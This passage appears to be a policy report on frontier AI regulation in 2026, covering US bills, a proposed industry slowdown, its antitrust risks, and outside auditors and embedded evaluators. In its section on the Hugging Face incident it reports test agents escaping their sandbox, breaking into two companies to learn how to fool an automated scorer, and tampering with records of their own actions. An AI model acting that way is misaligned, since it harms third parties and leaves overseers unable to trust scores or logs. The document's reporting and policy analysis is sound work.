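The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a sufficiently large model. A company that defies an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, the smallest company covered would owe a year of that revenue in 25 days. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, whatever the fine.

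Senators took up the subject in September, and their ideas ranged widely:

- Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules.
- Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and their draft would also override state laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relates from a Reuters report.
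- Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, along with a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

In October, Maria Cantwell added six principles, including mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Continuous testing would suit models that change after release better than a single check before launch would, but it would also require testers to keep working indefinitely.

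### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei thought that the most powerful systems might one day call for stricter rules than aircraft do. Less than six months later, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with two elements that Anthropic's June framework had not included: a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. The five principles are:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
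2. **Testing and auditing.** Assessment would not be left to the developer's word alone.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would have employee-like access inside the companies.
4. **A speed limit.** Developers would wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would provide for limits on how fast the most advanced capabilities develop.

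The proposed wait before a new model can be used in AI research is 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The longer wait would have a much larger effect. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in the summer of 2026, it would keep a new model out of AI research for roughly one generation, so researchers would mostly build each model with the help of older ones.

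A regulator would find this rule hard to enforce from outside because a company's use of a model in its own research, unlike a launch, is not public. Staff could also easily disagree about whether debugging a training program counts as improving the next model. These difficulties are one reason to want evaluators inside the company.

Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum standard that states can mostly exceed, and he would keep existing liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care. In June, Anthropic had been willing to accept narrow pre-emption of state laws in exchange for a strong federal law. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees with Amodei on liability and the states in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). But he thinks that even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread is "still woefully inadequate", and that the company's strategy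 encourages others to race.

### Who has to prove what

The three most developed plans would treat a dangerous model very differently:

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | The developer and an outside evaluator | The developer and CAISI | The developer and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier |
| **Who can stop a model** | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody | The Commerce Secretary |
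| **What the government must show** | One of four listed violations | Nothing, since it cannot block a release | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Speed in an emergency** | Fast-track lawsuits or temporary measures | The developer may launch when CAISI's deadline passes | An immediate order, for up to 45 days |
| **Developer's appeal** | Expedited judicial review | Not needed for a release | A hearing, then two levels of federal court |

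None of the proposals puts the burden of proof on the company as fully as drug approval does. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals would require developers to produce evidence of safety, but a developer could launch without first persuading the government.

How much the government should have to prove depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that a model has a probability q of being too dangerous to release. Blocking a safe model costs B, and releasing a dangerous one costs H. On average, blocking is better when

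q × H > (1 − q) × B, which means q > B/(B + H).

If releasing a dangerous model would do as much harm as blocking a safe one, the government should block a model once it is more likely to be dangerous than safe. If releasing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm, the government should block it once the chance of danger reaches 10%. A court that required proof that a disaster was likely would therefore allow many models that the government should block.

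The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because the Secretary has to justify a finding of risk, and a catastrophic risk only has to be "foreseeable and material". But the Act does not define how probable a risk must be to count as material. A judge could set the threshold so high that the power is useless, or so low that almost any strong model qualifies.

The Secretary would probably be the fastest decision-maker in a crisis. With Astra, a verifier with constant access could have raised the alarm in early August, weeks before the launch, when OpenAI gave its own warning. An agency that had to sue would also need to prepare its case, and it might have to wait for the evaluator to finish. That delay is a serious disadvantage when a model is already helping attackers, but the court is the main protection for a company that has done nothing wrong.

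### Capture, favouritism and delay

Amodei's proposals invite suspicion because his company, Anthropic, would benefit from some kinds of regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law that slowed every company equally would preserve that lead.

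The reply is that Anthropic's thresholds mostly burden Anthropic and its largest rivals. A start-up that spends $200 million a year on research would be exempt until its AI revenue passed $500 million. But rules that exempt small companies can still stop them from growing. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan as a tollbooth at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier, and says their effect depends on who pays. Karpf's objection also supports having a public regulator, since he thinks companies should not be trusted to set their own pace.

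Capture can also happen after a law passes. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its tests with the companies it evaluates, because they have the models and much of the expertise. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best. She suggests public comment and written reasons for each change, which are the usual American safeguards for binding rules. Anthropic suggests that the industry could pay evaluators through a common fund and that the government could assign good ones to companies at random, so that developers can't choose lenient ones.

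A president could also use a power to block releases to help friends. Anthropic's proposal would require an agency to hold models of equal ability to the same standard and forbid it to favour or punish a developer for unrelated reasons. The FRONTIER Act would send every emergency order to Congress. These provisions would help, but the FRONTIER Act gives the decision to a member of the president's Cabinet, who would also appoint the official who licenses the verifiers. The same politician could therefore influence who raises an alarm and decide how to respond. A commission whose members served fixed terms would be harder for a president to control, though probably slower.

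Delay is a problem even for supporters. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, and large developers would not have to publish their safety frameworks until a year after enactment. If Congress passed the bill on 1 April 2027, the frameworks would be due in April 2028. At the pace of 2026, about three or four generations of models would be released in that year. If the limits on state laws took effect before the federal requirements, the gap Khan warns about could open here too.

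Congressman Jay Obernolte's office argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules and keep oversight focused on the largest developers. Many Republicans have been less willing to act, partly because President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But in September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

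LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Neither that bill nor the AI Kill Switch Act had become law by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, though Trump will keep his veto.

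## Rival companies agreeing to slow down, and antitrust law

While Congress considered these bills, several AI companies began to discuss slowing down together without legislation. Many people had changed their minds after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. More than 1,200 AI workers then asked for tools to slow the whole industry. On 12 September, the heads of several leading developers publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, and four of their customers sued six days later.

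### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It gave the agents a lot of time and computing power for a set of hacking problems, some of which may have been impossible. The agents escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

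In late August, OpenAI published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published another. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini 2026: *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Before these reports, people had thought that only one or two agents were responsible (Washington Examiner 2026: *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

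METR and Redwood also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers to the test, as early reports had said. The agents had already found a way to produce answers they hadn't earned, and learning how the scorer worked would help them trick it into accepting those answers. They also tampered with the records of their own actions. This is more worrying than stolen answers, because developers rely on scorers and records to find out what their models are doing.

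The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after an internal alert. If OpenAI had belonged to a pact that required members to report such incidents, it could honestly have said on 15 July that it had nothing to report. Any agreement between developers who can't reliably monitor their own models would have the same weakness.

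OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the break-in began in May. OpenAI also hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how far those instructions contributed to the break-in.

### A petition for the means to slow down

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 28 July, a week after OpenAI took responsibility, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" in this field, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

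The petition had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. The only conspicuous absence Mowshowitz noticed among the leading developers was Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.

An early count, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the petition, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. In akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. The petition therefore doesn't show what most AI workers think. It matters because the senior people who signed it could change what their companies do.

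The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. This prisoner's dilemma explains why they turned to a government. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. He suggested that the United States and China could start without everybody else.

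Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the petition was "still softpedaling". He objected that a reader might take "emerging risks" to mean more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while some signatories were worried about human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it had to be to get so many signatures. He is probably right, but that makes the petition weak evidence of what the signatories would accept if a slowdown were actually proposed.

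On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outside parties could verify. The five state legislators behind it had sponsored the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. They wanted the companies to act because AI was moving faster than governments. But such an agreement could break federal antitrust law, and a statement from state legislators would not protect the companies.

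### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out his own plan on 12 September. He gives two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build the next generation. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which hurt nobody and did little financial damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

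That would be between March and September 2027. Nobody can test such a forecast in advance, but UK AISI later reported that both Astra models broke into a hardened network, which makes the necessary hacking ability more plausible. The result is weaker evidence about whether agents would choose to launch such an attack.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **One company.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
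2. **Democratic countries.** Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei expected some of this to be legally difficult without government support.
3. **The world.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can study those problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two for this work could greatly reduce the risk. He still opposes stopping altogether, and in his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

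Those two aims are hard to combine. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are roughly three to seven months behind the best American models, depending on the measure. If American developers alone slowed down enough to gain a year, Chinese developers could overtake them. Chinese progress might slow too, to the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models, but probably by less. To gain a year or two and keep the American lead, Amodei would need Chinese developers to slow down as well, so his third step is more necessary than its place at the end of the list suggests.

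### Support and opposition

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). On 21 September, OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards.

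The companies had agreed on a general direction, but none of these statements set a limit on training, a date or a penalty. The only specific promise was to give evaluators access.

Opponents of a slowdown fear economic harm as well as losing to China. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt many people who have never used a chatbot. Some supporters of the petition also worry about going too far. An OpenAI employee who signed it as viemccoy promised to resist "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

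Others doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that critics think the leading companies' safety proposals would entrench them against smaller rivals. Karpf raised a similar suspicion about Anthropic. But even if the leading companies would gain from a slowdown, they could still be right about the danger.

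### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, and courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. For example, if two bakeries agree to bake less bread, they can't defend themselves by showing that eating less of it would improve their customers' health.

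An agreement among competitors to limit output is a standard example of a per se offence. A joint pause looks very much like such an agreement, because developers that would otherwise compete agree not to build or sell certain products for a while.

Courts might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in the Act that competition is good, and an industry can't reopen that question in court. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product, but no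 developer can count on this.

The potential cost is high because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose that 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. Their loss is

10,000,000 × $20 × 12 × 0.05 = $120 million,

and the companies would owe $360 million. The inputs are made up, but they show how a small loss per customer can become a large bill.

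Antitrust law changes the earlier prisoner's dilemma because it punishes companies for making an agreement, whereas a fine for cheating helps them keep one. In the table of outcomes, two developers get 3 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If agreeing to slow down carries an average legal cost of more than 1 for each developer, both do better by racing, even if they trust each other completely.

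### Three kinds of agreement

**Sharing test results.** If OpenAI discovered that a model could attack a well-defended browser and told Anthropic, which then checked its own models for the same ability, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, since the exchange helps both companies find dangers and leaves each free to release what it likes. The legal risk grows if they also share launch dates, prices or detailed plans, because a company that knows its rival is months behind has less reason to hurry.

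Rival AI companies already cooperate to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. An American law from 2015 exempts the exchange of information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust claims, and it might cover some findings about models' hacking abilities. Companies can also share information through an intermediary. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have a voluntary arrangement for doing so, though Felstead found few public details about how it works.

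**A common release standard.** Developers could agree on how to test a model's safeguards and what counts as a good result. If each company then decides for itself what to release, the standard mainly helps customers and regulators compare products, so courts would probably apply the rule of reason here too. But if the companies promise each other not to release anything that fails, the standard starts to limit output. A smaller developer could also complain that its largest competitors had designed a test it couldn't afford.

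The National Cooperative Research and Production Act could help with joint testing. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $120 million in the example above. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would probably not protect a joint promise to hold back models.

The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on how firmly the companies commit to it. If each company stops on its own because of public pressure, there is little risk under section 1 of the Sherman Act because they have made no agreement. A court could find a contract between them to stop illegal per se. Coordinated pausing through a shared auditor, one of the versions proposed in 2023, falls in between, because one company's failed test still stops another's work.

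Felstead points out that the firm commitments, duties to notify, inspection and penalties that make a pause work better also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement and what its terms were.

| | What each company remains free to do | Likely legal test | What adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing test results** | Release any model at any time | Rule of reason | Sharing launch dates, prices or plans |
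| **Common release standard** | Decide whether to follow it | Rule of reason, if voluntary | A promise to withhold models that fail |
| **Joint pause** | Little, until the pause ends | Possibly illegal per se | Firm commitments and penalties |

### The subscribers' lawsuit

*Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September, tests the largest of these risks. Four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. Their only claim is under section 1, and they want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) lists the first case conference for 23 December.

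The case is unusual because the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and his rivals' replies accepted it, so the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. If a court applied the per se rule, it wouldn't matter whether the concerns were real.

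The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's written statement that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, which they present as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Two days after that statement, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law, and the plaintiffs present his remark as proof that the companies went ahead anyway. If this argument succeeds, company lawyers will advise executives not to ask for permission in public, which would make any agreement harder for outsiders to supervise.

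The companies have good replies. Several executives said that AI should advance more slowly, but the only specific step OpenAI accepted was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit what it can build. The plaintiffs also cite the July petition, but American courts generally protect companies that lobby the government together. Lehane's statement may be more useful to the plaintiffs, because it confirms that the companies worked together and leaves open what they discussed. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, those could matter more than the essay.

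The plaintiffs will also find it hard to show that anybody lost money. Subscription prices didn't rise, so they argue that customers paid the same for a product that improved more slowly than it would have under competition. They concede that the effect had not yet reached the products when they sued. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. There may still have been a slowdown, since better models might otherwise have come sooner, but a court would need some way to estimate what the companies would have built without it.

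### Whether the companies need a waiver

Altman's and Amodei's positions conflict less than the lawsuit makes them appear. Altman is probably right that most safety work can go ahead now. A company can publish its tests, hire evaluators and warn others about a dangerous ability without promising anyone that it will build less. Amodei's request matters more for limiting the pace of AI, the part of his plan that most resembles an illegal agreement.

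There are several ways to make the law clearer:

- Congress could exempt only the exchange of information about threats. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption of this kind in July, according to Mills.
- Congress could amend the 1984 research law to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and a review. Felstead suggests triggers such as a newly discovered dangerous ability.
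- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance. They withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked the public about replacing them.
- A group of companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for its view before starting, which the department calls a business review.

Of these options, only a change in the law would reliably protect the companies from lawsuits by customers like the plaintiffs in *Buist*. Federal guidance indicates what federal agencies are likely to do, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. An exemption for sharing information would do little to protect a joint pause.

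Felstead thinks a new law would be the cleanest solution and guidance would be quicker, but does not want AI developers to escape antitrust scrutiny in general. Guidance would suit companies that want to compare test results, but companies that agreed to slow down would still face the main legal danger.

American permission would not settle whether a pact was legal abroad. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, according to Constantin. Companies that sell models in Europe would have to judge for themselves whether a pact was legal there.

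### What one company can do alone

A company can avoid the antitrust problem by slowing down without an agreement. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue.

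A six-week delay at one company postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The effect depends on how much of AI progress the delay actually stops. Anthropic's other research continues, and so do its rivals. Suppose that the delayed training accounts for a third of Anthropic's progress, and Anthropic accounts for a fifth of progress at the frontier. Then dangerous capabilities arrive later by

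42 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 2.8 days.

These shares are invented to show the arithmetic. The calculation assumes that Anthropic doesn't recover the lost progress by moving its idle computers to other research. If it did, the effect would be smaller still. The effect would be larger if other companies depended heavily on Anthropic's discoveries, or if they followed its example and waited too.

With the same made-up shares, a six-week delay at every leading developer would postpone dangerous capabilities by 14 days, five times as long. Companies may lawfully follow a rival's example if each decides for itself. But if Anthropic asked the others to promise a delay in return for its own, it would risk making the kind of agreement that the plaintiffs in *Buist* allege.

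This arithmetic leaves out other benefits to Anthropic from six weeks. Better security could prevent the theft of the next model, and better monitoring could catch the kind of behaviour that OpenAI missed in July. Those benefits don't depend on what rivals do, but they mostly make Anthropic's own models safer.

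## Outside auditors and evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks, and outsiders have only the company's word for how it is using the time. To check, someone would have to read the company's records and talk to its staff. There are three main designs for such checks. Independent verification organisations are auditors that a government approves and companies hire. Graded audits are labelled with how much confidence their results deserve. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with roughly an employee's access.

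| | Verification organisations, under California's law | Graded audits, as proposed | Embedded evaluators, as at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Whatever the auditor and the company agree | From a few weeks with a model to the whole company | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team |
| **Who pays** | The company, at market rates | The company at the lower levels, someone else at the higher ones | Donors, in the case of the main evaluator |
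| **What the public learns** | The auditor's methods, and findings only if someone publishes them | A standard report, possibly redacted | The evaluator's conclusions, with redactions |
| **Power to stop a release** | None | None | None |

### California's approved auditors

Fathom wants expert bodies, independent of the industry, to test AI systems against outcomes that the government sets. This is close to the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed. Bills based on the idea have advanced in Virginia and Connecticut, and California has passed one, SB 813. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the bill's source.

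SB 813 was much weaker by the time it passed. An early version could have given developers some legal protection in lawsuits over certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A later version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards: a minimum based on California law and a more demanding set based on current best practice. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards.

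Governor Newsom signed a reduced version of SB 813 on 9 September, along with AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The text of the law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify and on what grounds they can lose approval (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Auditors applying for approval propose their own tests and methods. Companies don't have to hire an auditor, and those that do may pay for the audit as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

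Fathom's design relies on the government to set the outcomes, and this law sets none. Two approved auditors could therefore judge the same model by different tests, and a developer would have an incentive to choose the more lenient auditor. The state could withdraw approval from a lax auditor, but it might not notice the problem, because the yearly report each auditor must send has to cover its methods, funding and governance but not its findings.

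The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill even after the amendments. In a letter to the bill's author, BSA (2026) objected that the bill would not require auditors to have a minimum level of experience or independent validation of their methods, so state approval might lend credibility to weak auditors. This is a good criticism, and the agency could address it by setting strict criteria.

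BSA also objected to the law's effect on lawsuits. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system by a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. BSA fears that companies will feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves in court. They might, but the law puts almost no other pressure on developers to hire an auditor. BSA would rather have companies assess their own systems, which would again leave outsiders relying on the companies' word.

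To speed things up, Newsom has since signed an executive order on 18 September and released a plan for carrying out the new laws on 18 November. Fathom (2026) welcomed the order and described the plan as reflecting many of its own recommendations. California will then have approved auditors, but no one will have to hire them, while Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The federal FRONTIER Act would combine the two approaches by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier.

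### What each level of audit can catch

"Independently audited" could mean that three people used a model for two weeks or that a team spent years inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell the difference. The level describes the auditor's confidence in the findings rather than the company's safety, so a high-level audit could conclude that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

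| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: limited** | Weeks to a few months, mostly using several versions of one model from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| **2: moderate** | Months, with internal records, unredacted safety arguments and staff interviews | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
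| **3: high** | Years, with access to every model and decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| **4: very high** | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that no designer has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

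Brundage and colleagues call these costs loose estimates. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments in the necessary technology began soon.

They want auditors to examine the company and not only its products, because an audit can be right about one model and wrong about the danger. They describe four ways this can happen:

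- **The auditor examines the wrong model.** A company may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier one in the laboratory. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype.
- **The system changes after the audit.** OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version UK AISI had tested. Another company could just as quietly loosen them.
- **Safe parts combine into an unsafe whole.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software lets it use tools for hours.
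- **The public product is secure but the weights aren't.** Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

Some of the people behind this proposal work for organisations that would benefit from it, including Fathom and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. The proposal's estimates of what audits can miss go against that interest, so they are probably its most trustworthy part. At level 1, even a competent and honest auditor has to take the company's account largely on trust.

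METR's pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was roughly at this level. METR had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). Nobody paid METR, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

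Testing a finished model has limits that better tests can't remove. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which these tests don't measure. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the facts of the Hugging Face case support the argument.

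In September, Amodei published a plan to slow frontier AI development that begins with embedded evaluators. They would check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside employees.

Anthropic described its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI, now has a team with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic provides their desks and computers. Their access is nearly the same as that of the company's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*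 (2026).

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own risk assessments and that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove some sensitive information. The evaluators can't stop a training run or a release.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators start with expertise in testing frontier models and independence, so evaluators cannot own shares in the company. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said tests should also be repeatable. Only six outsiders can see the evidence, which makes this hard to achieve.

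### What METR could and couldn't publish

The value of this access became clearer on 5 November, when METR published two assessments of Anthropic. One checks part of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

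The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but "about two" would have given readers a more accurate impression. Only someone with both versions could know that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It also said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

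The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's work. Its main finding, reported by AP (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

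Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions marked in the report. The November subject was more sensitive because evidence of how Anthropic speeds up its research could show rivals how to do the same.

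METR handled the redactions about as well as it could. It had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

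These redactions are a serious limitation for a coordination layer. If OpenAI wanted proof that Anthropic was keeping to an agreed pace, it would need the evidence that Anthropic redacts to keep OpenAI from seeing it. The usual solution is a tester both companies trust. Brundage and colleagues also want the auditor's full report to go to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. At level 3, an oversight body would read the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself. No such body oversees METR's work at Anthropic.

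### Evaluators without a supervisor's powers

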